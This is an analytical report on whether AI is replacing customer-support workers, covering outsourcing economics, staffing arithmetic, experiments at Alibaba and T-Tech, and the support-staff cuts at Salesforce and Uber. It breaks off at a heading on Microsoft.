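# AI and customer-support jobs: the evidence on layoffs, buyers' savings and AI providers' margins

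## How customer support is staffed, and who is paid when AI does the work

Customer support workers answer questions by phone, chat or email and help customers with problems such as a late parcel or a double charge. Each enquiry they receive is called a contact. Companies can now give part of this work to AI support agents, which are programs that can answer customers and carry out tasks such as issuing a refund. These programs are built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

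Several large companies have cut support staff since 2024 and named AI as a reason. Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). In July 2026, Uber cut a tenth of the jobs in its support operation in a restructuring meant partly to "embrace" AI (UC Today, 2026, *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents*). Do such cuts show that AI is replacing support workers in general, and does the money saved reach the companies that sell the AI?

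### The work and its tiers

Support workers handle complaints, process orders and answer questions. In the United States, the job typically requires a high school diploma and brief on-the-job training, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, *Customer Service Representatives*.

Companies usually sort support work into tiers by difficulty, with routine requests in tier 1. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes a tier-1 job at an Indian call centre as a bundle of password resets, one-time passcode checks and questions about where an order is. Workers at this level mostly follow a script and have little authority to depart from it. When a request doesn't fit the script, they refer it to tier 2, where more experienced staff can diagnose a technical fault or approve an exception to the refund policy. Some companies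 have a further tier of specialists, such as engineers who can fix the product or fraud investigators at a bank. The boundaries vary by company, and in a small firm the same few people may do everything.

Difficult contacts generally have a longer handling time, the number of minutes a support worker spends on one contact. The routine tier therefore accounts for a smaller share of the work than of the contacts. If a company announces that AI now handles some fraction of its contacts, and those are mostly routine, the fraction of the work that AI handles is probably smaller.

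### In-house, outsourced and offshore

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,982,900 customer service representatives in the United States in 2022. Their median pay in May 2023 was $19.08 an hour, or $39,680 a year.

Customer support workers are employed in nearly every industry. Many work in-house, on the payroll of the company whose customers they answer. Others work for outsourcers, which are companies that supply support workers to other companies. Outsourced workers may be in the same country as the customers or abroad.

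Companies move calls abroad mainly for lower wages. American companies began doing so on a large scale in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the Philippines overtook India as the largest employer of call-centre workers about 15 years ago, Rogelberg writes. IBPAP's *Industry Overview* (2026), from the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association, puts employment in contact-centre and business process services at 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025. That was up from 1.62 million in 2024, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). Across the wider industry, which also includes programmers and animators, 65–70% of buyers are North American. Outsourcers do 75–80% of that industry's work, and foreign companies' own centres do the rest.

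The number of Filipinos who answer customers for a living is probably well below 1.68 million. That figure includes people who do accounting, human resources and content moderation for foreign companies, and government figures are much lower than the industry's own. For 2021, the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023) found 849,058 workers in the whole outsourcing industry, compared with IBPAP's 1.45 million. Only 465,248 of the government's total worked in customer relationship management.

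Filipino support workers earn roughly a seventh to a tenth of the US median, though estimates of their pay vary. Payscale's *Average Call Center Agent Salary in Philippines* (2026) gives average base pay of 242,751 pesos a year, a rough estimate from a salary website. That is about $3,900 at the exchange rate of roughly 62 pesos to the dollar implied by Rogelberg's figures. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2022 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* found average compensation of 334,524 pesos, about $5,400 at the same rate, in administrative and support services. Call centres earn most of that sector's revenue, but it also includes security guards and staffing agencies. Support workers' pay is ordinary by local standards, as the average full-time wage in the Philippines was 21,544 pesos a month in 2024, or about 258,500 a year, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time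 wage averages P21,544* (2025).

The buyer, the company whose customers need help, gets a much smaller discount than that. Philippine outsourcing firms took in $20,100 of revenue per worker in 2025, according to IBPAP, roughly four or five times what the worker earns. The difference covers supervisors, buildings, phone lines, idle hours and the outsourcer's profit. If AI makes one of these jobs unnecessary, the buyer stops paying the outsourcer's fee, so an estimate of savings based on Filipino wages would be far too low, and one based on American wages would be too high.

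Where the work is done also determines whose payroll shrinks. UC Today, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes what happened at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. As AI took over more of the bank's customer chats, hundreds of contractors lost their places at a Johannesburg support operation owned by an outsourcer, Nutun. Over six months the bank added more than 140 roles in its own Australian contact centres, so a count of only its Australian staff would show growth.

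Some staff reductions aren't counted as layoffs. BIEN Pilipinas, an association of Filipino outsourcing workers, says it has documented AI plans that led employers to put workers on "floating status", in which they remain employees but receive neither work nor pay. Guanzon (2026) reports this in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* ("BPO" is business process outsourcing).

### Why support was an early target

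*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with support workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, gives the clearest picture of why this work was attractive to automate. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao was receiving about 400,000 requests a day for chats about orders customers had already placed. Returns, refunds, repairs, exchanges and shipping fees made up more than half of all its support chats. With so many similar requests, even a small saving on each justifies a lot of engineering work.

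Much of the knowledge needed to answer customers was already in writing. Support workers at Taobao had a sidebar showing the customer's order history, and a searchable library of suggested replies and standard procedures for particular problems. The chats were also text, so a model could learn from any past conversation, and Alibaba trained its assistant on service chats and order details. Alibaba could also tell fairly quickly whether the assistant worked well, because customer support produces more feedback on individual pieces of work than most office jobs do. The company could measure how long each chat took, ask the customer for a rating from one to five, and check whether the customer came back with the same problem within three days.

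Labour makes up as much as 95% of a contact centre's operating costs, according to a 2022 estimate from the research firm Gartner that Ravindran and colleagues cite. Some of that spending goes on finding and training replacements, because workers often leave.

High turnover also makes it easy for a company to shrink its support team without layoffs. It can stop hiring and wait for attrition, meaning staff leaving of their own accord, and it may have nothing to announce.

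Automation is still not easy. To change a booking, an AI support agent needs access to the booking system, which may be decades old. Ashish Nagar, whose company Level AI sells software to contact centres, told UC Today that this access is often the main obstacle: "It's the API, not the AI". An API is the interface one program uses to give instructions to another.

### AI that assists and AI that answers alone

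Companies use language models in customer support in two ways. In the first, the software helps a worker who still deals with the customer. Paul Catacutan Aquino answers emails and chats about billing, subscriptions and technical problems for an outsourcer in Davao City. He told Guanzon that AI tools are a big help in writing replies, summarising information and finding ways to address a customer's concern, but that they are sometimes wrong and some concerns still need a person.

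The assistant that Ni and colleagues studied at Alibaba was of this kind. Customers talked to a human worker throughout, and the assistant gave the worker a written diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The worker could send this text, edit it or ignore it.

In the other arrangement, the software answers the customer and a person takes part only if something goes wrong. The industry calls it a resolution when the AI support agent closes the contact by itself, and an escalation when it hands the contact to a support worker. According to UC Today, Commonwealth Bank said in May 2026 that its chat platform was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a support worker. Such figures are hard to compare because sellers define a resolution differently, and some count customers who give up.

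The same company often uses AI both to answer customers alone and to assist its workers. Taobao's customers began with a chatbot, which looked up their orders and offered solutions from a fixed set. Those it couldn't satisfy could go on to a support worker, who might have the newer assistant to help. So we can infer very little about jobs from the fact that a company "uses AI in customer support". Only software that answers alone removes a contact from the workers' queue. Assisting software can still reduce the number of workers a company needs, though less directly, if it shortens handling time and the number of contacts doesn't rise enough to offset the time saved.

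### Following one dollar

When a buyer has its own employees answer routine contacts, most of the money it spends on the work goes on those employees. When it outsources the work, it pays an outsourcer, which covers its workers' pay and other costs from that money. Outsourcers have traditionally billed by the hour, but those in the Philippines are moving away from this as AI changes the economics of the business, according to *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing* (Ammachchi, 2026). An outsourcer that bills by the hour loses revenue if it uses AI to finish the work sooner.

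Now let an AI support agent take over the same contacts. The amounts below are invented, and only the order of the payments matters.

1. The buyer pays 40 cents to a support-software seller, a company that sells AI support agents. The buyer has saved 60 cents.
2. The seller usually builds on a model that another company trained. It pays 10 cents to that model developer, for instance OpenAI or Anthropic, and another 6 cents for hosting, phone lines and software that turns speech into text and back.
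3. The model developer pays 5 cents to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in data centres. This covers the inference cost, the computing cost of running a trained model to produce answers.

Of the dollar that used to pay for people, the model developer received 10 cents and kept 5 as gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the service. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, so the developer's is 5/10, or 50%. The seller received 40 cents and paid out 16, so its gross margin is 24/40, or 60%.

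Operating margin also subtracts all other operating costs, including research, training new models, salespeople and offices. If those come to 7 cents, the developer still makes money on every answer its model produces, but it loses 2 cents overall on 10 cents of revenue, an operating margin of −20%.

The companies involved vary from case to case. A large buyer can skip the seller and build its own AI support agent on a developer's model. An outsourcer can buy the software and keep part of the saving. Alibaba based its assistant on Qwen, its own family of language models, so it was buyer, seller and developer at once and paid no outside model developer.

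### Why replacement need not mean profit for AI companies

AI could replace a large share of support workers and still leave the companies that sell it with thin profits. In the example, the buyer kept 60 cents because the AI cost 40, but that price can change. If many sellers offer software of similar quality, they will have to undercut one another, and more of the saving will stay with buyers or pass to their customers through lower prices. Model developers face the same pressure, because sellers can switch from one developer's model to another's.

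Routine support may also be poor business for developers of the most advanced models. Ravindran and colleagues observe that the software now taking over tier-1 phone calls in India runs on modest language models, because password resets and payment reminders don't require anything better. Sellers of support software may have the least reason to pay for an expensive model for the contacts that are easiest to automate.

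Costs could make AI developers unprofitable even where sales are strong. In a forecast that Ravindran and colleagues cite, Gartner warns that AI vendors subsidise part of the price, and that by 2030 AI could cost more per resolution than many offshore workers. A developer that charges less than its inference cost loses more money with each contact its model answers. If it raises the price enough to make a profit, some buyers may find workers in Manila cheaper.

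AI companies can earn money from customer support without layoffs. A developer can charge for the drafts and summaries that a worker like Aquino uses, and he keeps his job. If a company closes an American call centre, blames AI and moves the calls to the Philippines, its workers lose their jobs even though the model developer may have sold nothing.

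## How AI changes the number of support workers a company needs

The number of support workers a company needs depends on how much work reaches them and how much of it each worker can do in a year:

workers needed = contacts × share reaching a person × handling time ÷ productive hours per worker

AI can change every term in the staffing calculation. An AI support agent that closes contacts by itself lowers the share of contacts that reach a person, and an assistant that drafts replies can shorten handling time. The number of contacts may rise if getting help becomes easier. Productive hours are the hours a worker spends on contacts, excluding holidays, training, breaks and waiting for the next call. They could fall if AI handles the easy contacts and leaves workers with only the hard ones.

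### A worked example

Suppose a company receives one million contacts a year and people answer all of them. Each contact takes 10 minutes, and each worker has 1,200 productive hours a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The contacts take 10 million minutes, or about 166,700 hours, so the company needs about 139 workers.

The company then buys an AI support agent that resolves half of the contacts. This halves the number of workers it needs only if those contacts took as long as the others. Suppose AI resolves the easy ones, which used to take workers 6 minutes each. Since the average was 10 minutes, the other half took 14 minutes each. Workers still have 500,000 of these longer contacts to handle, which is 7 million minutes of work, 30% less than before. The company needs about 97 workers to do it.

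| Contacts a year | Share reaching a person | Handling time | Workers needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 10 minutes | 139 | |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 10 minutes | 69 | −50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 14 minutes | 97 | −30% |
| 1,200,000 | 50% | 14 minutes | 117 | −16% |

In the last row, contacts also rise by a fifth, and nearly half of the reduction disappears.

The company may be able to get from 139 workers to 97 through attrition alone. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) cites industry estimates that about 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, or roughly 5% a month. If the company stops replacing them, it reaches 97 in seven months, or about fourteen if turnover is half as high. It then has to start hiring again to stay at 97, so its job advertisements reappear even though the team is 30% smaller. The people who lose out are mostly those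 it would otherwise have hired.

### When AI assists the worker

The best-known evidence on software that assists support workers comes from the same study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They followed a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in chats that averaged about 40 minutes. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies and linked to internal documents, and the worker decided what to send.

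The company introduced the assistant gradually, through small online training sessions. Two trainers from the firm that made it ran the sessions and could hold only a limited number each week, so people on the same team got access at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. On an average team, 5% of workers had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare how workers' output changed after they got access with how it changed over the same months for workers without it. Their data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 got the assistant.

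On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, an extra 0.3 on a base of about two. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Chats became only 8.5% shorter, but output rose by more than that because workers also handled more chats at the same time. Staffing needs depend on output per hour, so the 15% figure is the relevant one. In the worked example, a 15% gain would reduce the number of workers needed from 139 to 121 before the company buys any AI support agent.

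Less experienced and less skilled workers gained more than the average, resolving 30% more problems per hour. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This is probably because the assistant's makers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it, so it gave newcomers advice that the best workers didn't need. A company with high turnover should gain more than one with a stable team because it always has many newcomers. But the assistant also made newer workers less likely to quit, so a company relying on attrition to reduce its staff would shrink more slowly.

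Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they might have favoured their better workers. To check for this, the researchers used the date when the first person on each team got access, instead of each worker's own date, and found almost the same effect on the length of chats. An earlier pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the assistant, gave similar results. The 14% gain that Rogelberg and others quote comes from a 2023 draft of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 15% in the final version, published in 2025.

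Ni and colleagues report a larger, fully randomised experiment at Alibaba that found a much smaller gain in speed. Alibaba used ID numbers to randomly divide 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job into two groups. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 of them had an AI assistant and 3,045 did not.

Access to the assistant cut the time workers took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, so there wasn't much time to save there. Workers also ignored most of the suggestions and used them in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%. If workers' time fell by the same proportion, the company in the worked example could do without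 about six of its 139 workers.

The assistant had no average effect on how often customers contacted Alibaba again about the same problem, which they did within three days after 38% of chats. Each repeat contact adds to the volume the company has to staff for. Ni and colleagues point out that, during the experiment, Alibaba didn't change its rules about what workers could offer customers. A quicker diagnosis does little for a customer who wants a refund that the rules don't allow.

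The effects varied greatly with workers' skill. The table divides the workers into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. The reply-time figures estimate the effect on workers who used the suggestions, and the other columns give the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not the worker used it. A dash means no statistically clear change.

| Workers, by earlier ratings | Reply time | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within three days | Customer rating (1–5) |
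|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −12% | −5.7% | – | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −6% | – | – | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −13% | −2.3% | – | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | – | – | – | – |
| Highest fifth | +9% | – | +0.9 points | −0.28 |

The top performers replied more slowly, their ratings fell and more of their customers contacted Alibaba again. They still identified problems slightly faster than before, and their chats didn't become significantly longer. Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted the way these workers handled several customers at once. When they used it, they seem to have spent more time in other chats before returning to the one they had left, and more customers contacted Alibaba again within ten minutes. The researchers found little support for several other explanations they tested, such as harder cases or too much trust in bad suggestions, but the evidence for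 disruption is indirect.

Both studies suggest that an assistant mainly helps a company's weaker and newer workers. The size of the saving is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 15% comes from long technical chats spent mostly on diagnosis, while Alibaba's 1.1% comes from short chats about parcels and refunds. Both assistants are also old, and a 2026 model would probably give better suggestions.

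### When AI handles the whole contact

In a recent test at T-Tech, AI saved about as much work as in the example above. T-Tech pays customers a bonus for referring friends, and customers often ask about the rules. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an eight-day experiment in which these customers were randomly assigned to either T-Tech's existing scripted chatbot or a new AI support agent. Each handled about 17,500 conversations.

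The old chatbot closed 63.3% of conversations without a person, and the new agent closed 80.8%. The share reaching a person therefore fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but the time support workers spent per customer fell by only 30.4%. These figures imply that a conversation that still reached a person took about a third more of a worker's time than before. Stoianov and colleagues don't say why, but we'd expect this if the new agent took the easier conversations.

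The new agent probably solved more problems than the old chatbot, rather than just making more customers give up, since 28.9% of its customers came back within 48 hours, compared with 34.1% of the old chatbot's.

Resolution rates can mislead buyers about how much labour an AI agent saves. In an earlier nine-day trial at T-Tech, one version of the agent, which the company had trained partly to imitate its workers' standard answers, closed 78.6% of conversations but reduced workers' time by only 11%. The version T-Tech eventually chose closed slightly more conversations, 84.4%, but reduced workers' time by 28.6%, more than twice as much.

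The trial also included GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which closed 85.2% of conversations and saved 29.2% of workers' time. T-Tech preferred its own agent because it wanted to control inference costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier. It trained a fairly small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and runs it on its own computers. T-Tech therefore got nearly all of the labour saving that GPT-5.5 offered without paying OpenAI.

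We can't assume that other support work would go as well. The T-Tech agent looks up information and answers questions on one subject, and it can't change anything in a customer's account. The test also lasted only eight days.

Alibaba tested an AI support agent on broader work in August 2024, with much weaker results, though the technology has improved a lot since then. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. For 302 workers, the AI agent handled chats about standard problems while the worker watched and stepped in if necessary, and the worker handled all other chats. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

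Only 5.8% of the chats in the experiment were standard enough for the software, and it finished 35% of the ones it took on without a worker stepping in, which works out to about 2% of all chats. Alibaba had assigned a worker to supervise even those.

Customers whose chats the software finished alone were no more likely to come back with the same problem, and their chats were 65% shorter than similar ones with a human worker. But they gave ratings 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the software communicated, since it seemed to solve problems about as well as workers did. Across all the chats that qualified for the software, including those in which a worker stepped in, ratings fell by 0.41 points and repeat contacts didn't change significantly.

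When the software failed, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. It took 9.5% longer when the worker decided to step in, 19% longer when a monitoring program detected a problem the software couldn't solve, and 41% longer when the program detected that the customer was frustrated. Once the customer was frustrated, it was often too late to repair the damage. In these chats, workers wrote less, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and the share of customers who came back was 6 percentage points higher.

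These increases are in the length of the whole chat, including the part before the worker took over, so we can't treat them as increases in handling time. Still, they suggest that the 97 workers in the worked example may be too few. The example allows a person 14 minutes for a hard contact whether or not AI has tried it first, but the contact could take longer if the customer arrives angry or has to explain everything twice.

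T-Tech's 81% and Alibaba's 35% measure different things. T-Tech counted every conversation about its referral programme, including simple ones that its old chatbot already handled. Alibaba's customers normally went through a basic chatbot before they reached a worker, so that chatbot had probably already answered many of the easiest questions before the new software was used. A company that already has a decent chatbot should count only the additional contacts that a new product keeps from reaching workers. At T-Tech, the increase was 17.5 percentage points.

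### Cheaper contacts may mean more contacts

So far the number of contacts has mostly stayed fixed, but it may rise as each contact becomes cheaper. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes this argument about call centres and calls it an example of Jevons paradox, Rogelberg reports. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Slok expects companies to respond similarly to cheaper support, by serving more customers and opening more channels.

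Employment grows only if contacts increase enough to outweigh the reduction in work per contact. In the worked example, AI lowers the workers' time per contact received by 30%, so contacts would have to rise by 43% for the company to need 139 workers again. With an assistant that lets each worker resolve 15% more problems per hour, a 15% rise would be enough.

There is some reason to expect AI to increase the number of support workers a company needs. Many people avoid contacting a company because they dread the queue, or they give up while waiting. If a reply comes in seconds, some of them will ask. The company could also offer help at night, in more languages or for small questions that it now sends to a help page.

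I doubt, though, that demand for support is as flexible as demand for coal was. Coal buyers could use more when the price fell, but most customers already pay nothing for support and contact a company only because something has gone wrong. Cheaper support doesn't cause more problems such as missing parcels. The new contacts are also likely to be small questions, which AI is best at resolving, so fewer than half of them might reach a person.

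Slok's argument applies better to AI that assists workers than to AI that answers customers alone. An assistant makes human support cheaper, so a company might offer it to more customers, whereas an AI support agent mostly makes it cheaper to provide support without a person. Slok's evidence is the growth of call-centre employment in the Philippines, which could also come from companies moving existing work there.

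### Why an experiment can't predict headcount

An experiment can measure how much working time AI saves, but the employer decides how to use that time. If an assistant raises its workers' output by 15%, the company with 139 workers could cut 18 jobs and provide the same service as before. It could keep everyone and handle 1.15 million contacts instead of a million. Or it could keep everyone, handle the same number of contacts, and have about 1.3 minutes to spare on each, which it could use to shorten queues or give customers more help.

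In Alibaba's test of its AI support agent, some of the saved time went into better service. The workers who had the software handled their other chats slightly faster, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Wang and colleagues found that these workers also switched away from those chats less often and for less time. The experiment compared two groups of workers over 17 days and didn't test a smaller workforce, so nobody lost a job as part of it.

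Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they didn't design their study to measure effects on total employment or wages. They couldn't see the company's overall demand for workers. They point out that a company whose novices become more productive might hire more novices, or it might look for AI that replaces them. Stoianov and colleagues didn't study the effect on jobs at T-Tech either.

Practical limits can also keep a company from cutting jobs when AI saves hours. The company must staff for its busiest hours, so AI that mainly handles contacts at quiet times does little to reduce headcount. Smaller teams need more slack to answer equally fast, because a few long calls can occupy everyone. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, raised another limit with Rogelberg, saying that AI may let workers serve more customers but that people can process only so much.

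Competition could raise or lower employment. If one company uses AI to offer faster support and wins customers from a rival, the first company may need more support workers while the rival needs fewer. An experiment inside the first company would not count the jobs lost at the rival.

Companies can respond to the same productivity gain in different ways. A company whose customers wait 40 minutes on hold can use the hours AI saves to answer them sooner. One that already answers promptly and needs to reduce its costs is more likely to cut jobs.

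## Companies that cut support staff and kept the cuts

Some employers say that AI has already let them run customer support with fewer people. One of them, the Swedish payments company Klarna, later went back to hiring humans. The five companies in this section have announced no such reversal, but they reveal very different amounts about what they did. Six questions help in reading any case of this kind:

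1. What AI did the company introduce, and when? If the jobs went first, the software wasn't yet doing the work.
2. How many support workers did it have before and after, and does the count include outsourcers' staff? A percentage of an unknown number can't tell us how many jobs went.
3. Did the company lay workers off, move them to other jobs, or stop filling vacancies?
4. What reason did it give, and to whom? An executive may describe the same change differently to investors and to staff.
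5. What else was going on? Companies also cut jobs because they hired too many people, want fewer managers or are moving work abroad, and a return-to-office rule can push people to quit.
6. Who has checked the figures, and does the company sell the AI it credits?

| Company | Support staff before | Reduction | How people left | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | About 9,000 | About 4,000 | Moves and unfilled vacancies, by its own account | Chief executive |
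| Uber | Not disclosed | 10% of the support organisation | Job cuts, plus an order to relocate | Spokesperson |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | No job figure; over $500 million saved | Not disclosed | One anonymous person |
| Allianz Partners | About 14,000 on the phones | 1,500–1,800, mainly in call centres | Severance deals and early retirement | Chief executive |
| Workday | Not disclosed | About 400, mostly in customer operations | Job cuts | Regulatory filing |

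### Salesforce

Salesforce sells customer-management software and Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. In early 2025 it put Agentforce on its own help site to answer customers' questions. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that CEO Marc Benioff said on a podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show, that the software had handled 1.5 million conversations and support workers about as many, with nearly identical customer satisfaction. He said he had cut the support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads".

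Salesforce may have cut the 4,000 jobs without laying off that many people. A spokesperson said that support cases had fallen and the company no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. The company also told People Matters that it wasn't actively cutting these roles. In January 2026 Salesforce wrote that the team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment".

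The company has been less consistent about how many people it moved. In May 2025 Robin Washington, its chief financial and operations officer, said it had moved roughly 500 customer service workers so far that year, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce 'Reduced Some Hiring Needs' With AI*. In July Benioff wrote in the Financial Times that Salesforce was redeploying "thousands" of employees. He was describing the whole company, but many of them probably came from support, according to March (2025), in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles*. After the podcast, the company said it had moved "hundreds". A 2026 Salesforce article also describes hundreds of support engineers moving, including a woman who now works on contract renewals.

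These accounts are hard to reconcile with a cut of 4,000. If Salesforce moved fewer than a thousand people and laid nobody off, more than 3,000 of the original 9,000 must have quit in about eight months. That is roughly 5% a month, the turnover of an ordinary call centre, and it would be surprising at Salesforce, whose support staff include engineers who had stayed for seven or eight years. The decline may have begun before Agentforce arrived, in which case AI didn't cause all of it. The 9,000 may also have included contractors, the number of people moved may have been closer to Benioff's "thousands", or the 4,000 figure may be too high.

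The cut is also larger than we would expect from the software's share of the work. In the worked example in the previous section, an AI support agent that resolved the easier half of all contacts reduced the number of workers needed by 30%. At Salesforce the software handled half of the conversations and the team shrank by 44%. Agentforce also didn't resolve every conversation it handled. By January 2026 it had handled 2.6 million, and Salesforce put its resolution rate at 63%. At that rate, it would have resolved only about 950,000 of the 1.5 million that Benioff counted. Some of those customers might otherwise have read a help page and never contacted a worker. One possible explanation for the large cut is that Salesforce had more support staff than it needed before it introduced the software.

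Zachary Stauber, who leads the team that runs Agentforce on the help site, needed to double the group that checks the quality of the software's answers, and he recruited from the support organisation. Those employees no longer count as support workers, but the company still needs them to answer customers with AI.

Salesforce's savings figures are also hard to reconcile with its job cuts. Benioff said on the podcast that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025. In October he put the saving at about $100 million a year, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Says AI Customer Service Saves $100 Million Annually* (2025), and Fortune (2026) gave the same figure the following April. If both figures describe the same saving, support used to cost about $590 million a year, or $65,000 for each of the 9,000 workers. Cutting 4,000 workers at that average cost should have saved about $260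 million a year. The cost of running and supervising the AI could explain the difference, or most of the jobs cut may have been cheaper ones in countries such as India.

Cutting the support budget doesn't necessarily save the company money. When Salesforce moves a support engineer to sales, it still pays the salary, so it saves money only if it would otherwise have hired someone else for the sales job. Washington projected that the first 500 moves would save $50 million a year, or $100,000 per person, which makes sense as the cost of the outside hires that Salesforce avoided.

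Salesforce's support staff shrank while the company grew. It had nearly 73,000 employees in January 2024, Fortune (2025) reports, and 83,334 two years later, according to International Business Times UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026). Some of the growth may have come from acquisitions, such as the data company Informatica. But Salesforce says it hired thousands of people in 2025, and it was adding jobs in sales and in teams that build AI systems for customers. It was also restructuring in other ways, for example by cutting more than 1,000 roles in February 2025 while hiring salespeople for its AI products.

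Salesforce's layoffs in 2026 fell mainly on staff outside customer support. The February round cut just under 1,000 roles in marketing, product management, data analytics and the Agentforce team, according to *Salesforce Lays Off Nearly 1,000 Employees in Early 2026 Cuts* (Semjonova, 2026). In June the company eliminated 86 positions in California across sales, administration and technology, Quartz reports. In August it gave notice to 133 people in California and Washington state, mostly in engineering and management. International Business Times UK put Benioff's remark about needing "less heads" in its headline about the layoffs, although he had made it a year earlier and was talking about support.

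### Salesforce as a witness to its own product

All the figures for the support team come from Salesforce's executives and press office, and the company has a commercial reason to make them impressive. Bloomberg notes that Salesforce has been vocal about its own use of Agentforce to show business clients what the product is worth. Benioff announced the $100 million saving at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Salesforce's stake in AI support has grown since then, as it agreed in June 2026 to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, which also sells AI support agents (Salesforce, 2026).

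As a seller of AI software, Salesforce gains by overstating the reduction and by crediting AI with a reduction that had several causes. If it had too many support workers in 2024, saying so would not help it sell software. Its announcements to employees and the public instead emphasize retraining and moves to other jobs, which may be why the same change is described as 4,000 fewer support workers in one place and hundreds of new careers in another.

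Benioff's account is still some evidence, because the people who use Salesforce's help site are its customers, and so the most likely buyers of Agentforce. If the site stopped giving useful answers, they would notice, and a sales pitch built on it would backfire. Mitchell reports that one former employee called the account a lie and wrote on LinkedIn that the AI was "not ready for primetime", but one person's post doesn't settle the matter either. Salesforce probably now answers its customers with a much smaller team, but the exact size of the reduction, and how much of it was due to Agentforce, are far less certain.

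Even if every figure is right, an ordinary buyer might not do as well. Salesforce doesn't pay another company's mark-up on Agentforce, its own engineers can fix the software when it fails, and it could move experienced support staff into checking the answers.

### Uber

On 22 July 2026 Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, its customer-service organisation. A spokesperson said the company was working "to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". According to Bloomberg's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), this was the first time Uber had tied layoffs to AI.

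Uber's internal explanation was mostly about organisation. Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, told staff in a memo that it had become "too complex and siloed". It had made some progress with AI, she wrote, but "we cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes". By her account, Uber was reorganising so that it could use more AI later; she didn't claim that software had already taken over a tenth of the work. Cole (2026), in *Uber Cuts 10% of Customer Service Team as AI Reshapes CX Operations*, similarly reads the cut as a sign that companies have to simplify their processes before AI can do much for them.

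Uber was already using AI in support, though. In an interview that OpenAI published as a customer story, Uber described it as a "co-pilot" for staff, including customer service workers, meaning that it assists them. The company had also said in May 2026 that it would slow hiring because of its internal use of AI. AI may therefore have reduced the need for some of these jobs, but Uber has given no figures for contacts, resolutions or handling time that would show this.

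Uber also told remote workers in the division to relocate to a hub office. Some will probably refuse and leave, which would shrink the team by more than the announced 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing the division's headcount before and after July would therefore combine these departures with the announced cuts.

Then, on 2 September, Uber announced that it would cut about 10% of its entire workforce, about 3,300 people. According to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi wanted fewer layers of management and an end to "micro-teams", in which a manager has only one or two people. He also said that only about 1% of employees would stay remote. Sriram, in *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID*, also cites competition from robotaxis and notes that Khosrowshahi, unlike several other technology executives, didn't blame AI. The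 same wish to simplify the company might be enough to explain the cut in support.

We can't turn the July percentage into a number of support workers because Uber doesn't publish the size of the division, and not everyone in it answers customers. Uber lists managers, planning teams and staff at walk-in centres for drivers alongside its support representatives. Outsourcers also seem to do some of the work, since Uber has advertised for someone to oversee training at its outsourcing partners. The 10% wouldn't include any change in the number of people those partners employ.

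### Microsoft

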